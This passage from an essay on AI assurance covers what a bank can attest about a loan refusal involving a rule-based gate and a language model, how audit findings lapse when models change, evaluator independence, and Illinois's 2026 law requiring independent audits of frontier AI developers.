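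### A statement about one refusal

For the applicant with a debt ratio of 45%, the bank could sign a statement like this one:

> On 14 August 2026, our lending system received application 101, which listed an annual income of 52,000 and monthly debt payments of 1,950. We did not check these figures against another source. Version 12 of our lending policy, then in force, requires refusal if debt payments exceed 43% of income. The stated payments were 45% of the stated income. Our software gate enforced this rule, and with these payments it would have blocked approval at any stated income below 54,419, whatever our language model recommended. The loan officer's account approved the refusal that afternoon, and our mailing company sent the letter the next day. This statement does not cover whether the stated figures were true, why the language model recommended refusal, how carefully the officer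 reviewed the application, or how we decided other applications.

An auditor can check each sentence in the first three paragraphs against evidence such as the request, the committed policy text, the gate's settings and the mailing company's list. The statement also gives the applicant a real reason, because the gate's rule was enough to determine the outcome. It needs no evidence about which model ran. If only the bank signs the statement, it is still an assertion. An accountant who examined the evidence could add an opinion that the bank had stated the facts fairly, in all material respects.

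The bank could attest to much less for an applicant with a ratio of 39%, whom the gate would pass but the model recommended refusing. It could identify the model, if it had evidence of which one ran, and report a test: "We ran the model 50 times on the application as submitted and 50 times with a different postcode. It recommended refusal 45 and 44 times, respectively." This suggests that the postcode made little difference, but it doesn't give the reason for the refusal, even though applicants like this one most need an explanation of the model.

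### When the model changes

A failure rate can expire, but the statement about application 101 doesn't, because it describes a past event. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They also propose combining occasional deep audits with reviews after major changes and automated checks of whatever changes fastest.

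For the bank, the conditions could include the digests of the model, the prompt and the gate's rules. Software can compare these with the digests of the versions in use, much as the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues does not load a model whose hash differs from that of the tested one. A rented model is harder to check, because the provider may update it without telling the bank.

An update also restarts the count of clean cases. If the provider replaced the model halfway through a test of 300 applications, the 150 clean cases from the new version would support only the claim that its failure rate is below 2%. Adding the old cases would help only if the auditor had reason to think both versions behave alike.

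A developer's risk report also can't provide assurance about models more capable than those it covers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, but even a favourable finding wouldn't have applied to a more capable successor.

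### The auditor's independence

Accounting standards require the practitioner to be independent of the client, although the client usually pays the fee. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR avoids that conflict by relying on donations and accepting no payment for its evaluations. The companies it evaluates do give it usage credits and access to models. A company could withdraw these from an evaluator whose findings it disliked, so refusing a fee doesn't remove all the pressure.

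Control over publication matters at least as much as money. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that since 15 October, six METR staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their analysis. This arrangement is closer to AAL-2 than a review of one document would be. However, the reviewers work inside the company on its hardware, and they may come to share its assumptions.

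Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to audit the auditors.

### Audits that the law requires

Most laws on advanced AI make developers publish information about their own risk management. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, finds no equivalent requirement in California's or New York's law.

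The duty applies to frontier model developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor must assess whether the developer meets the law's requirements for its "frontier AI framework". According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), this published document must address catastrophic risks and how the developer reduces them, as well as cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the developer's own use of its models. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that auditors must assess whether internal controls work and whether there are material gaps.

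McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says that the developer must give the auditor the materials reasonably needed, including unredacted ones. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the developer has to publish only a high-level summary, within 30 days, but must give state officials the report if they ask. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger penalty is at most 0.6% of revenue for a company above the revenue threshold.

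These are mainly claims about policies and controls, which auditors know how to check. But each developer writes its own framework, so a company that commits to less may find it easier to comply. The law also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", and the first audits will come before the AICPA's revised attestation standards take effect in 2029.

None of this would help the refused loan applicant, because the Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools is closer to the applicant's situation, and it requires an independent audit every year. That audit can reveal unequal selection rates between groups, but not why the tool scored a rejected candidate as it did.
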